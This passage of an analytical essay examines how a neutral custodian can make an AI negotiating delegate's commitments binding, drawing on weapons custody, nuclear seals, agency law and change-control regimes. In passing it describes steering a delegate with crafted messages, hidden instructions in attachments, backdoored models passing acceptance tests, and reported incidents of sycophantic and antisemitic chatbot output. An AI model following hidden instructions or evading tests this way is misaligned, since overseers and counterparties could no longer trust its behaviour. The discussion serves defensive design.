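The Nepali Times described a stricter "double key" system, widely used elsewhere, in which an army and the UN each hold the keys to one of two sets of locks. Nepal's two sides disagreed over it, and their final agreement did not give the UN a key.

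According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the request of Nepal* (2007), the Maoists registered 3,475 weapons, stored 2,855 of them, and kept 96 to protect their leaders. The remaining 524 were one fewer than the agreement allowed for guarding the camps. The Nepal Army stored the same number of weapons as the Maoists, of equivalent types, in Kathmandu under the same monitoring.

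The monitors could verify only what the Maoists had declared. The Maoists had registered nine people for every weapon, and UN News' *UN in Nepal concerned at reports that Maoists retain arms* says the mission asked them to explain this. In June 2007 a large explosion shook one of the smaller camps, and a second United Nations report of the same title (2007) concluded that the Maoists had not disclosed all their improvised explosives. Registration was more useful when declared weapons turned up in the wrong place. The newspaper Republica reported that after the authorities detained 19 Maoist soldiers with nine guns, UN monitors used the bar codes and serial numbers to trace the guns to one camp's guard force. The guns were returned to that camp.

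The UN mission left before the two sides had settled the future of the Maoist army. When its final *Report of the Secretary-General on the request of Nepal* (2010) came out, three weeks before its mandate ended in January 2011, the parties still had no agreed plan for monitoring the weapons afterwards, and 11 of the 15 alleged violations considered in the last few months were still under investigation. Karin Landgren, the mission's head, refused to hand the monitoring equipment to the government without the Maoists' agreement, according to Republica's *No arms handover sans accord*. The two sides agreed on a successor only "at the last hour", Landgren said in *Nepal*, a UN news item from the day the mandate expired.

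Monitoring passed to a committee of the main political parties. In September 2011 the Maoists gave this committee their keys at six of the seven main camps. Commanders at the seventh refused because they had received no formal directive, according to Republica's *Keys handed over in six cantonments*. In April 2012 the committee put the Nepal Army in charge of the camps and the containers, which held over 3,000 weapons, according to The Hindu. The army, one of the two former enemies, therefore ended up with both sets of weapons, although by then Maoist leaders were part of the process that decided this.

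### Bougainville: two keys

On Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, the UN held keys to weapons containers. The island's factions had fought a long war over independence before signing a peace agreement in 2001. The Autonomous Bougainville Government's *Weapons disposal* summarises the three-stage plan that followed. Fighters first put their weapons in containers with one lock. They then moved the weapons to fewer containers with two locks, and the UN kept one of the keys. In the third stage, they were to destroy the weapons.

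Thieves broke into some of the containers. A United Nations report (2003) said in March that about 95 weapons stolen from one faction, the Bougainville Resistance Force, had not been returned. The parties suspected former fighters linked to the Me'ekamui Defence Force, which had stayed out of the peace process. After several thefts, the organisers put a second lock on the small first-stage containers as well, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament*. At the UN Security Council's *4728th meeting* (2003), a UN official reported direct contacts with the people responsible for earlier break-ins and said he expected the weapons taken from one of the island's 22 containers to be returned soon.

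A second key protects against a dishonest key-holder but not against a burglar. The agreement also did not bind groups that had never signed it. A delegate's custodian faces both burglars and groups outside its contract, so it needs guards and network security.

In July 2003 the UN certified that the second stage was complete, although it knew that former fighters, businessmen and criminals still had guns. It had no target number to meet. As its envoy explained at the UN Security Council's *4805th meeting* (2003), the UN instead consulted people across the island and found that they felt more secure than at any time since the crisis ended. The Resistance Force still wanted to destroy the stored weapons, while its rival, the Bougainville Revolutionary Army, preferred to keep them in storage. The UN declared the whole plan complete in May 2005.

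### Seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors also rely more on detecting tampering than on preventing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency closes containers of nuclear material with seals that anyone could cut off with ordinary tools, but a cheat can't easily replace them. Inspectors photograph the random scratches inside a metal seal before they use it, and compare the scratches with the photograph afterwards. Electronic seals record when someone opened them, and cameras cover the time between visits. A hash in a delegate's manifest similarly reveals an edit but doesn't prevent one.

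A broken seal goes unnoticed until someone checks it. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, but it aims to detect the diversion of such material within one month. A state that broke a seal just after an inspection might therefore finish the components about three weeks before anyone was due to notice. Seals and cameras that report remotely can close this gap.

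Even prompt warning may achieve nothing. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, then expelled the inspectors. Other governments knew within days but failed to prevent North Korea's first nuclear test almost four years later, in October 2006.

### How much warning is enough

Whether reversible custody protects the other side depends on three lengths of time. Let *w* be the time between the owner's first step towards withdrawal and the moment it can use what it has withdrawn. Let *d* be the time before the other side finds out, and *r* the time the other side needs to protect itself. Custody works if

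*w* − *d* > *r*

The left-hand side is the warning time. In Turner's plan, *w* is at least about three days. Observers living at the site might keep *d* to about an hour, which leaves nearly three days to respond. If observers visited only once a week, *d* could reach seven days and the other side might get no warning.

In Nepal, *w* was a matter of minutes, because a commander only had to unlock a container. The sirens were still useful because *r* was short too. The Nepal Army had put the same number of weapons in storage as the Maoists and kept the rest of its arsenal in its own barracks. The Maoists also stood to lose their seats in parliament and the cabinet. With North Korea, other governments never found a response that worked, so no *r* was short enough.

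For a delegate that makes a promise, *r* is the time the counterpart needs to find an alternative. Suppose the valve supplier may withdraw its delegate on 60 days' notice, and the buyer needs nine months to find and approve another supplier. The notice is seven months too short. If the buyer's factory can use only this supplier's valves, no notice is long enough, so the contract has to rule out withdrawal until the supplier has delivered.

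A threat needs a different calculation, because an entrant is pleased to see the delegate go. What deters it is the time it would have to spend in a price war first. Suppose that the payoffs in the entry game build up evenly over a year and that the incumbent gives notice on the day the entrant arrives. If the delegate fights for a fraction *f* of the year and the incumbent accommodates for the rest, the entrant gets

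2(1 − *f*) − *f* = 2 − 3*f*

This is negative only when *f* is above two thirds, so the notice period has to be longer than eight months. If the market lasts ten years, the notice has to be almost seven years. With notice that long, a right of withdrawal is worth little to the incumbent, and a fixed term would be simpler.

### Weights can be in two places at once

All these arrangements assume that nobody can use a stored weapon elsewhere. When a state puts a warhead in storage, it has one fewer on its missiles, and making another takes plutonium, a factory and time. A principal can copy its delegate's weights in minutes, and the copy works as well as the original. If the principal kept a copy when it deposited the weights, *w* is zero. The counterpart can't learn what the principal can still run by counting what the custodian holds.

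Turner's observers could inspect the launchers for substitutes. To check for copies of weights, observers would have to search every computer that the principal owns, rents or borrows. Even an honest principal can't prove that it has no copy. The custodian could carry out the last stage of training, so that the principal never had the final weights, but the principal could still train a similar model.

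A principal with a copy of the delegate can run an altered version and send its messages under the delegate's name. It doesn't need an altered version if it is willing to act in person or to overrule the delegate afterward. In the valve case, the buyer might receive a proper acceptance at $100, then an email from the sales manager cancelling it.

The supplier can also use a private copy to test thousands of versions of its next message until it finds one that makes the delegate reject the buyer's offer, then send that version to the custodian. Input restrictions that make steering harder, such as a form with a few fixed fields, also leave fewer such messages to find.

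A custodian that stores a weapon takes away its owner's ability to use it. Storing an AI agent's weights doesn't have this effect, because the principal can keep copies, so the custodian has to take away the copies' authority instead. The principal can then run as many copies as it likes, provided that nothing they produce has any effect.

### Making the delegate the only one who can act

A signing key is the simplest way to distinguish the deposited delegate from a copy. The custodian's hardware generates a private key that never leaves it, and the supply contract names the matching public key. The custodian uses the private key only to sign what the deposited delegate produces. A copy of the delegate running elsewhere can then write a convincing acceptance but can't sign it. The supplier must not generate the key, because it could keep a copy, and a key is even easier to copy than weights.

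The supplier might later announce a new key and claim that the old one was compromised. The contract can require a waiting period before any new key takes effect, with notice to the buyer on the first day. For software, this period has to provide the delay that Turner expected from distance and reassembly, and it should be longer than *r*.

Requiring signatures from both the supplier and the custodian, as in Bougainville, would give each of them a veto. This works when the parties need a container to stay shut, or when a delegate has promised to refuse something, such as any sale below $90. But if the delegate has promised to accept an offer, the supplier can break that promise by withholding its signature. A delegate that has committed itself to accept an offer, or to fight an entrant, therefore needs an arrangement that requires only the custodian's signature.

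Control of money binds the principal more tightly, because a payment doesn't depend on anyone's later cooperation. Suppose the supplier's delegate has promised refunds for late deliveries, and the supplier has paid $500,000 into an account that only the custodian can draw on. The delegate can order refunds up to that amount even if the supplier's managers object. For refunds above that amount, the buyer still depends on the supplier. A standby letter of credit is similar. The bank promises to pay when the beneficiary presents certain documents, and the bank's customer can't cancel the promise alone.

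The contract can also provide that only messages with the custodian's signature can accept, reject or change an offer. The sales manager's email then has no legal effect on the agreed deal. But such a clause binds only those who have agreed to it. A second buyer who doesn't know about the arrangement can usually hold the supplier to a deal with its sales manager, because the law protects people who reasonably rely on someone's apparent authority. If the supplier sells its whole output to the second buyer, the first buyer gets no valves even though it holds a valid acceptance.

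### Can the principal take the authority back?

An AI delegate isn't a legal person, so the custodian would hold the legal authority and use the delegate to decide how to exercise it. In English and American law, a principal can ordinarily revoke an agent's authority at any time, even if it has promised not to. The principal may owe damages for breaking that promise, but once the other side knows of the revocation, the agent can no longer bind the principal. An incumbent or supplier could therefore defeat much of the engineering simply by giving notice of revocation.

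The main exception covers powers given as security. The US Supreme Court discussed it in *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (1823), where a borrower had given his lender a power to sell the borrower's shares in two ships if he failed to repay. The court said the borrower could not have revoked this power while alive, because it was the lender's security for the loan. But it held that the power lapsed when he died, because the lender had no ownership interest in the ships.

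England's Powers of Attorney Act 1971 gives more protection. If a power of attorney is expressly irrevocable and is given to secure an obligation owed to its holder, the giver can't revoke it without the holder's consent while the obligation lasts. The power also survives the giver's death or bankruptcy.

A promise to a counterpart fits this exception fairly well. The supplier owes the buyer valves on agreed terms, and can grant a power to conclude the sale as security for that duty. The English rule concerns obligations owed to the holder of the power, who here would be the custodian rather than the buyer. The supplier could address this by promising the custodian directly that it will perform the sale. The American *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law, allows someone to hold such a power for a third person's benefit. No court appears to have applied either rule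 to an AI delegate.

The parties could also avoid making the delegate the supplier's legal agent. Sales contracts sometimes let a named outsider, such as a valuer, fix the price. The supplier could sell the buyer an option to purchase 10,000 valves at whatever price the deposited delegate sets under the agreed rules. The delegate would only be setting a price, so there would be no delegated authority for the supplier to revoke. The supplier could still refuse to deliver, but the buyer would have a clear claim for damages.

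A threat is much harder to protect. The incumbent owes the entrant nothing, so a power to start a price war doesn't secure any obligation to the entrant. The incumbent could create an obligation to someone else, for instance by selling its customers a right to buy at a very low price if a rival enters. The custodian could then hold the power to set that price as the customers' security. After entry, however, the two firms would together gain 5 units by ending the price war, and they could buy the customers out if the customers valued the low prices at less than that. Competition authorities might also object to an arrangement designed to keep rivals out.

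### Actions that nobody can hand over completely

Legal authority covers only some of what a principal does.

| Action | What the custodian can control | How the principal can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an offer | The only signature the contract recognises | Break the contract and pay damages |
| Paying money | An account that only the custodian can draw on | No easy way, up to the amount in the account |
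| Transferring a digital asset | The only key that can move it | Ask a court, or whoever runs the system, to reverse the transfer |
| Setting a price | The price in the contract or the online shop | Add fees, give secret discounts or run out of stock |
| Delivering goods | Very little | Deliver late or badly |
| Making statements and holding private talks | Very little | Speak for itself |
| Decisions that the law reserves for directors or officials | Advice only | Ignore the advice |

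A price war needs low prices, goods to sell and staff who want to sell them, and the custodian controls at most the first. Suppose the incumbent's product normally costs $100, and customers would pay $70 in a price war. The incumbent puts $3 million in the custodian's account, enough for the delegate to pay a $30 rebate on 100,000 sales. When the entrant arrives, the incumbent raises its list price to $130. Customers still pay $100 after the rebate, so there is no price war, even though the delegate has done everything it promised.

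The delegate could instead increase the rebate so that customers pay $70 whatever the list price. But it would then pay $60 on each sale, which would empty the account after 50,000 sales, and the incumbent would have recovered half the money through its higher price. The custodian therefore needs control of the list price as well, though even then the incumbent can decline to stock its shelves.

The entrant has to include all this in *q*, its estimate of the chance that it will meet accommodation. Suppose again that it puts the risk of the custodian letting a change through at 10 per cent. *q* then stays below one third only if the separate risk that the incumbent bypasses the delegate is below about 26 per cent. An incumbent that can freely reprice, restock or ration its goods will have trouble persuading anyone that this risk is so low.

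When the custodian can't have exclusive control over an action, the parties can give it exclusive control over money tied to that action. The incumbent could leave a deposit that the custodian must give to a charity if a rival enters and the incumbent fails to fight. With a 3-unit deposit, accommodating would bring the incumbent 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets from fighting. The entrant might still offer to share its own gain from avoiding a fight, and since the two firms together gain 5 units that way, the deposit has to be larger than 5. That is more than the incumbent earns from an uncontested market, but the custodian returns the deposit at the end of the term if the incumbent keeps its word, so the incumbent's main cost is the lost interest.

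An ordinary escrow agent could run this scheme without AI. A delegate would be useful mainly for judging whether the incumbent had really fought, for example when its prices were low but it had nothing to sell.

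## Updating the delegate without losing the commitment

A delegate that can sign contracts or spend its principal's money can still do so when it is making mistakes. The parties therefore need a way to repair it during the term, but any repair procedure could also let a party escape the commitment.

### Reasons to change a frozen delegate

Two incidents in 2025 show how quickly a company may have to alter an AI model already in use. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. Two days later it edited the model's system instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In July, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X. xAI traced this to a change in the surrounding software, not in the underlying model, and said the change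 had been live for 16 hours.

Both companies could act fast because nobody else had to agree. Both faults came from recent updates, so a freeze would have prevented them. A frozen delegate's faults are more likely to be ones that nobody noticed before the deposit. For instance, the valve supplier might discover that its delegate follows instructions hidden in a buyer's attachments.

The delegate's circumstances can also change. A government may impose sanctions on a company the delegate is dealing with, or a new tariff may raise the supplier's costs. The delegate can usually learn such facts through its normal inputs. If another company hosts the model, that company may withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API. A custodian that holds the weights itself avoids this problem.

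### Telling a repair from a retuning

Most repairs also retune the delegate, because they are meant to change what it does. Suppose a delegate should take 10 per cent off a $100 list price for bulk orders, but applies the discount twice and charges $81 instead of $90. Correcting the error costs every bulk buyer $9. If the manifest specifies a single discount, an examiner can confirm the error by reading the manifest. But if the only instruction is to "negotiate firmly but fairly", the examiner has no standard for deciding whether a tougher version corrects a fault.

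A genuine repair can also have side effects that benefit the principal. Training a delegate to ignore instructions hidden in attachments may make it slower to believe a buyer's honest evidence of a cheaper rival. The custodian can't find such effects by comparing the old weights with the new, because training can change billions of numbers slightly and nobody can tell from those changes how the delegate will behave. The effects may have little to do with the subject of the training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then answered a set of unrelated questions with hostile or deceptive responses about a fifth of the time.

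A principal can bias its delegate in its own favour even when every repair it requests is genuine. Suppose a supplier's delegate has twenty errors, ten that favour the supplier and ten that favour the buyer, and the supplier reports only those that favour the buyer. Each repair would pass any test, but together they make the delegate tougher on the buyer. The buyer should therefore be able to report errors too, and the custodian should correct all known errors together.

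The timing of an update request is weak evidence of bad faith. A request made just after the buyer has built its factory looks suspicious, but that is also when the delegate first receives real offers and real faults appear.

### Commitment versus flexibility

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this difficulty in the case of a single person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to overspend. He also expects to learn later how much he needs to spend, which nobody else can verify. If outsiders could verify the need, a contract could allow extra spending only when he needed it, and he would lose nothing by committing himself. Because they can't, any rule that lets him spend more when he needs to also lets him overspend when he is tempted.

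Amador and colleagues then look for the best restriction he could impose on himself in advance. They find that it always includes a minimum level of savings. Under certain conditions on how his needs vary, this minimum is the only restriction. Whenever his need exceeds some threshold, he spends the same amount, however great the need. The stronger the temptation compared with the variation in real needs, the less freedom the best rule allows.

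A principal faces a similar temptation once the counterpart acts. Before the entrant arrives, the incumbent in the entry game wants a delegate that will fight, but afterwards it is tempted by the 2 units it would get from accommodating. The savings result suggests leaving the principal free to change things that pose little temptation, such as the delegate's spelling, and setting a hard limit on the behaviour the counterpart relies on. It also shows that if an examiner can verify that a fault is real, the parties can get the same commitment while giving up less flexibility.

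The comparison is limited because nobody else reacts to the saver's rule, so he loses only a little if it is slightly too loose. An entrant does react to the incumbent's rule, and the incumbent loses the whole benefit of the threat once the entrant's estimate *q* of the chance of accommodation passes one third.

### No changes before expiry

The strictest rule forbids all changes until the term ends. It gives the counterpart the most assurance, and the custodian doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. It is probably the best rule for talks that last an afternoon.

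Over longer terms, the rule's downside depends on how much harm a fault could do before the end date. The rule also has an exception that the parties can't remove. If new sanctions make a sale illegal, the custodian has to stop the delegate from making it, whatever the contract requires. The parties should plan for such cases, because otherwise the principal will have an incentive to look for legal problems when keeping its promise becomes expensive.

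### Changes with the counterpart's consent

A rule that both parties must consent to changes in the delegate seems fair, and it works for many promises. Suppose a buyer pays $100 in advance for a part that is worth $130 to it and costs the seller $80 to make and ship. The seller's delegate has promised to ship after payment. Once paid, the seller would save $80 by changing the delegate so that it doesn't ship. But the buyer would lose $130, so it will refuse the change, and the seller can't profitably pay it enough to agree.

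If the seller's costs unexpectedly rise to $150, it can offer the buyer $140 to cancel the shipment. The buyer gets $10 more than the part is worth to it, and the seller loses $10 less than it would by shipping. The rule releases the seller from its promise, but only on terms that leave the buyer better off.

In the entry game, by contrast, both firms do better after entry if the delegate accommodates, so the entrant will consent to that change. The entrant can foresee this, so it enters, just as it would if the incumbent had no delegate. Requiring consent protects a promise because the person holding the veto would suffer from the change, but it doesn't protect a threat because that person would benefit from the change.

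*Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) reports that courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid later amendments, so the firms can't rely on one to bind themselves. It quotes a 1919 New York judgment by Benjamin Cardozo: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." To keep a threat binding, the contract therefore needs another party who can veto amendments and doesn't benefit from peace between the firms.

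The custodian is one candidate, and a third party that the firms can't pay is another. Gerratana and Koçkesen cite a 1993 model by Bernard Bensaid and Robert Gary-Bobo in which contracts that the parties can revise still work as commitments in some games, because one party can't compensate the other. A charity whose rules bar it from taking money from either firm might work, if it had some reason to refuse.

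Attar and colleagues propose a defence against renegotiation that needs no third party. In their example, an employer has promised a worker pay that depends on results. Once the work is done, both would prefer fixed pay, because the worker dislikes risk. But if she expects the switch to fixed pay, she has no reason to work hard. The contract therefore lets her secretly report any new offer to an automated system, which tosses a coin that only she can see. Depending on the toss, her original contract becomes better or worse for her. She then accepts the new offer only if the toss went against her, which makes offering new terms too costly for the employer.

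Attar and colleagues have written a working version as a program on a blockchain. The method doesn't carry over directly to the entry game, because the entrant would never sign a contract designed to make its own entry unprofitable. The method might help if the incumbent had a contract entitling its customers to low prices after entry, and wanted to show that it wouldn't pay them to give up that right.

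Even for promises, a buyer can abuse a veto by refusing a genuine security repair or charging for agreeing to it. Consent also becomes impractical when a delegate serves many buyers. If each of 200 buyers independently has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a harmless repair, the chance that all agree is about 13 per cent. The custodian could keep running the old version for buyers who refuse, but it would then have to host two delegates.

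### Changes after a delay

Under a delay rule, the principal may change the delegate, but the change takes effect only after a fixed time. Suppose talks last 10 days and the delay is 14 days. A change requested on the first day would take effect four days after the talks end, so for this negotiation the delay has the same effect as a complete freeze.

With this protection, a fault can do damage during the wait for a repair. Suppose the commitment is worth $5 million to the principal, and a serious defect would cost the principal $2 million a day until repaired. A fourteen-day wait would then cost $28 million. If the chance of such a defect is *p*, the expected cost is $28 million × *p*.

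| Chance of the defect | Expected cost of waiting | Value of the commitment | Is the delay worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.4 million | $5 million | Yes |
| 18% | About $5 million | $5 million | About even |
| 20% | $5.6 million | $5 million | No |

The answer at 20 per cent depends on how long the delegate works and how long the delay lasts. The calculation assumes that the delegate goes on working after the talks, for example by handling orders. If it stops on day 10, the defect can cost at most $20 million, and the expected cost falls to $4 million. A delay much longer than the period it has to protect adds cost without adding protection, so shortening it to 11 days would also help. The delay would still outlast the talks, but the expected cost of waiting would be $4.4 million.

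A principal can get around a poorly designed delay rule by planning ahead. It could request a softer delegate 14 days before the talks, then decide on the first day whether to make the change. It could also file a new request every day so that one was always ready. The custodian should therefore show the counterpart all pending requests before the counterpart commits. Each request should take effect automatically on its date, so that the principal can't keep it in reserve.

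For a threat, the delay must last long enough to make entry unprofitable. In the entry game, with its one-year market, that means more than eight months of fighting, the same as for a notice of withdrawal.

Delays of this kind already protect money on blockchains. A *smart contract* is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold its users' funds. Its administrators can often replace the code, and malicious new code could take the money. A *timelock* requires them to announce the replacement and wait, which gives users an "exit window" to withdraw. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* rates rollups, which are networks that process transactions outside the main Ethereum blockchain. To reach Stage 1, a rollup must give users an exit window of at least seven days for any upgrade that doesn't come from its Security Council, a group of trusted signers. IPTF, the Ethereum Foundation's task force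 on institutional privacy, puts the Stage 2 delay at 30 days.

Abuse is fairly easy to catch because anyone can read the pending change on the blockchain, but users have to notice it early enough to leave. If withdrawals take five days, a seven-day delay gives them two days to find the change, understand it and decide whether to leave. IPTF cites a 2025 study in which 86 per cent of 129 projects allowed instant upgrades with no exit window.

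Garcia (2026) reports in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana* that in April 2026 thieves took $280 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. The security company BlockSec found that any two of five signers could make administrative changes immediately, because Drift had no delay in place. A delay might have given the other three time to react. Drift said that the attack involved "durable nonces", a Solana feature that keeps a signed transaction valid until someone submits it. A custodian should make its approvals expire, so that nobody can collect signatures in a quiet month and use them during a negotiation.

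A buyer can use the exit window as a blockchain user does, by leaving before the supplier's new delegate takes over. The window doesn't help a buyer whose factory has already been built to need the supplier's valves.

### Changes within a plan approved in advance

The parties can also agree at the start which changes they will allow later. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a device. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer get specific future changes authorised along with the device.

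FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing each change that states the result it must achieve, and an impact assessment that weighs the benefits and risks. The FDA wants only a few changes, each specific enough to test, and all of them must stay within the device's intended use. Retraining on new data to improve accuracy can qualify, as can adding support for another make of scanner.

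Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and avoiding false alarms. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. The developers also compared the two versions across patient groups to confirm that the new one was not worse for any group.

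A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks seizure of its device or a court injunction. But it makes the changes and keeps the records itself, and the FDA doesn't intend to re-examine changes made according to the plan when the manufacturer next applies for authorisation. Users learn of changes mainly from the labelling. This arrangement is reasonable for a company that wants its device to work well. But a principal may want its delegate to work badly for the counterpart, so the custodian should check every change before it takes effect.

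Several other details would need to change for a delegate:

- Fibresolve's update had to be at least as good as the old version. A delegate's update has to be equally tough, because the counterpart can suffer from a change in either direction.
- The FDA doesn't object if a manufacturer never makes a change that its plan allows. A principal with the same freedom could choose whichever approved version suited it on the day. The plan should instead name an outside event that triggers each change, such as a new tax rate.
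- The FDA asks whether a change will apply to all devices or only to some. A delegate's repairs should normally apply to all counterparts, because a repair for a single buyer is more likely to be aimed at that buyer.

Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers could not identify the reasons. Manufacturers may find it hard to predict which repairs they will need, and principals would have the same trouble.

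The plan also needs to be specific, because one that allowed "improvements to negotiating performance" would permit almost any change to the delegate. The European Union's AI Act likewise spares a provider from a new assessment for a change it defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

### The custodian's approval after testing

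If the parties can't predict the repairs, they can let the custodian test and approve each one as it comes. US voting machines are subject to a similar system, and the officials who run it also worry that somebody will use a routine update to change an outcome. The federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies a voting system in an exact configuration, and a manufacturer has to go through the commission to change it.

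The EAC's *Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0* separates minor changes from modifications. A minor software change affects one distinct component, doesn't change the vote-counting logic or the system's accuracy, and takes a laboratory less than about 100 hours to review. An accredited laboratory decides whether the change is minor and sends the EAC its reasons and hashes of the changed software. The EAC makes the final decision. Anything larger is a modification, and the laboratory must test the changed parts and every part they affect, and check that the whole system still works together.

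Until 2019, the EAC had used the quicker procedure mainly for hardware. EAC's *NOC 19-01* (2019) extended it to software because security threats were evolving rapidly and local requirements kept changing. A typical change from May 2026 added a new server model to the ClearVote 2.5 system because the existing model was going out of production (EAC, 2026). A delegate's custodian would have to be more careful with such a swap, since different hardware can change a borderline decision. The custodian should keep spare machines of the same model.

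The EAC can also grant an emergency waiver for changes that a state can't hold an election without. The manufacturer and the state's chief election official must apply together at least five days before the election, with the results of whatever testing a laboratory has had time to do. The EAC publishes the waiver, which expires 60 days after the election, and the manufacturer must report on how the system performed. A custodian could also publish its emergency waivers and set an expiry date for each. In place of the second applicant, it could require an independent examiner to confirm that the delegate can't do its job without the repair.

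If a manufacturer puts an unapproved change into use, the EAC can decertify the system and suspend the manufacturer's registration. But the system stays certified while the EAC investigates and gives the manufacturer a chance to correct the problem. A ten-day negotiation would be over by then, so a delegate's custodian has to prevent unapproved changes, for example with a key service like the one the Agentic AI Foundation describes.

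The voting rules depend on separating the counting logic from everything else. In a delegate built on a language model, the logic that decides whether to accept an offer is spread through the weights and the instructions, so hardly any change to either can count as minor. The parties can restore the separation by writing the promise in ordinary code outside the model. For instance, a few lines of code can enforce the valve supplier's rule of accepting any offer of at least 1.2 times cost, while the model handles questions and explanations. The custodian could then approve most changes to the model without risking the promise.

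Where the model makes the decisions, the custodian has to rely on acceptance tests, which a model with a hidden trigger can pass. Suppose a disguised retuning has a 15 per cent chance of approval. This is well below the one-third chance above which the entrant in the entry game should enter. But if the incumbent can submit three independent versions, the chance that at least one is approved rises to 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent, and the entrant should enter. The contract should limit the number of requests, and the custodian should tell the counterpart about each one it rejects.

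### Emergency halts and forfeits

The last rule allows no changes, but lets someone stop the delegate in an emergency. This limits the damage from a fault without requiring anyone to judge a new version. With the defect that costs $2 million a day, stopping the delegate after one day would save $26 million compared with waiting out the 14-day delay.

A halt also returns control to the principal, so the incumbent could halt its delegate after entry and accommodate the entrant itself, just as it could by blocking the renewal of a key. A right to halt therefore makes the threat not credible unless using it costs the incumbent more than the 2 units it gains.

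The parties can create that cost with a forfeit, a sum that the incumbent pays if it halts the delegate. Like the money that the incumbent loses if it fails to fight, the forfeit has to exceed 5 units to be safe, because the entrant could share its gain from the halt with the incumbent. The forfeit must not go to the entrant, which could return it to the incumbent. If the commitment is a promise rather than a threat, the forfeit should go to the counterpart as compensation.

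A saver's best rule can require him to waste money, such as by paying an outsider, even when his need is greatest. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) showed this, correcting Amador and colleagues' conclusion that the best rule never requires such waste when there are only two possible levels of need. An exit that costs money can therefore be better than a free exit or no exit.

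A forfeit also discourages honest halts. Suppose halting the delegate would forfeit $5 million, while a defect is losing the principal $2 million a day. The principal would let the defect run if it expected a repair within two and a half days. If the harm falls on other people, the principal may not halt the delegate at all. The custodian should therefore have its own power to halt the delegate, without triggering the forfeit, when the delegate is breaking the law or endangering someone.

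The contract could also refund the forfeit if an examiner confirms that the fault was real. Examiners make mistakes, however, so the forfeit has to be larger, like the penalty in passive escrow. If the examiner would believe a faked fault with probability *e*, the forfeit *F* must satisfy

*F* > 2/(1 − *e*)

If the entrant can share its gains, the 2 becomes a 5, and the forfeit must exceed 10 units if the examiner is fooled half the time.

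When the commitment is a promise, the parties can often avoid forfeits by deciding in advance what happens while the delegate is halted. The valve supplier's contract could let the buyer purchase at 1.2 times cost whenever the delegate is out of service. The supplier then gains nothing by stopping a delegate that would have accepted that price. This works only if the parties can write down acceptable default terms, which is harder for a merger than for valves.

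### Different rules for different changes

A contract doesn't have to choose one rule for everything. For a promise like the valve supplier's, the parties might combine them as follows:

| Change | Rule | What the custodian checks |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a failed machine with the same model | The custodian acts at once | Recorded conversations produce identical answers |
| Closing a security hole in the surrounding software | The custodian acts at once and tells both sides | The same, plus a review of the changed code |
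| Updating a tax rate or cost index | The advance plan sets the date and the source | The figure matches the official one |
| Correcting a breach of a declared rule | Either side may report it; an examiner confirms it | The new version follows the rule and otherwise behaves as before |
| Retraining the model or rewriting its instructions for any other reason | The buyer must consent, or the change waits until the term ends | The new version passes the original acceptance tests |
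| Stopping illegal or dangerous behaviour | The custodian halts the delegate, and default terms apply | An examiner reviews the log afterwards |

The entrant's consent does not work as a safeguard, so a threat needs a stricter version of this table that allows no retraining before the term ends. This may not hurt the incumbent much, because its delegate only has to cut prices if a rival enters, and a program that simple seldom needs an update. The hardest case is a threat that requires judgment, such as deciding whether a new product really competes with the incumbent's own. That delegate may well need correcting, but allowing corrections gives the entrant some reason to doubt the threat.

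## Who could serve as custodian

Most of the rules for repairing a delegate leave the custodian with something to decide, such as whether an update is a genuine repair. The parties therefore need an organisation that they can trust with decisions as well as files. It should have seven qualifications:

- Independence: neither side owns it, provides most of its income or can dismiss it.
- Security: it can stop thieves from copying the weights and intruders from altering them.
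- Computing power: for hosted custody, it has machines that can run the delegate, and spare ones.
- Competence: it can run acceptance tests and judge a proposed change.
- Solvency: it will outlast the term and could pay for a loss it caused.
- Legal standing: it can sign contracts, hold keys and money, and answer for its mistakes in court.
- Acceptance: both sides agree to it before either has a reason to want a lenient custodian.

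The custody fee is a poor guide to a custodian's independence. Suppose a custodian earns $20,000 for holding the valve supplier's delegate and $2 million a year from the supplier's other business. The supplier doesn't need to offer a bribe, because the custodian already knows what it could lose. The contract should require the custodian to disclose all its dealings with both sides, including investments. AI developers have not set a strong example of independent oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

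### Guarding the weights

The usual measure of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; ordinary cloud data centres |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded buildings; outside security reviews |
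| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | More than one person must approve sensitive access; frequent checks of systems against a known good copy |
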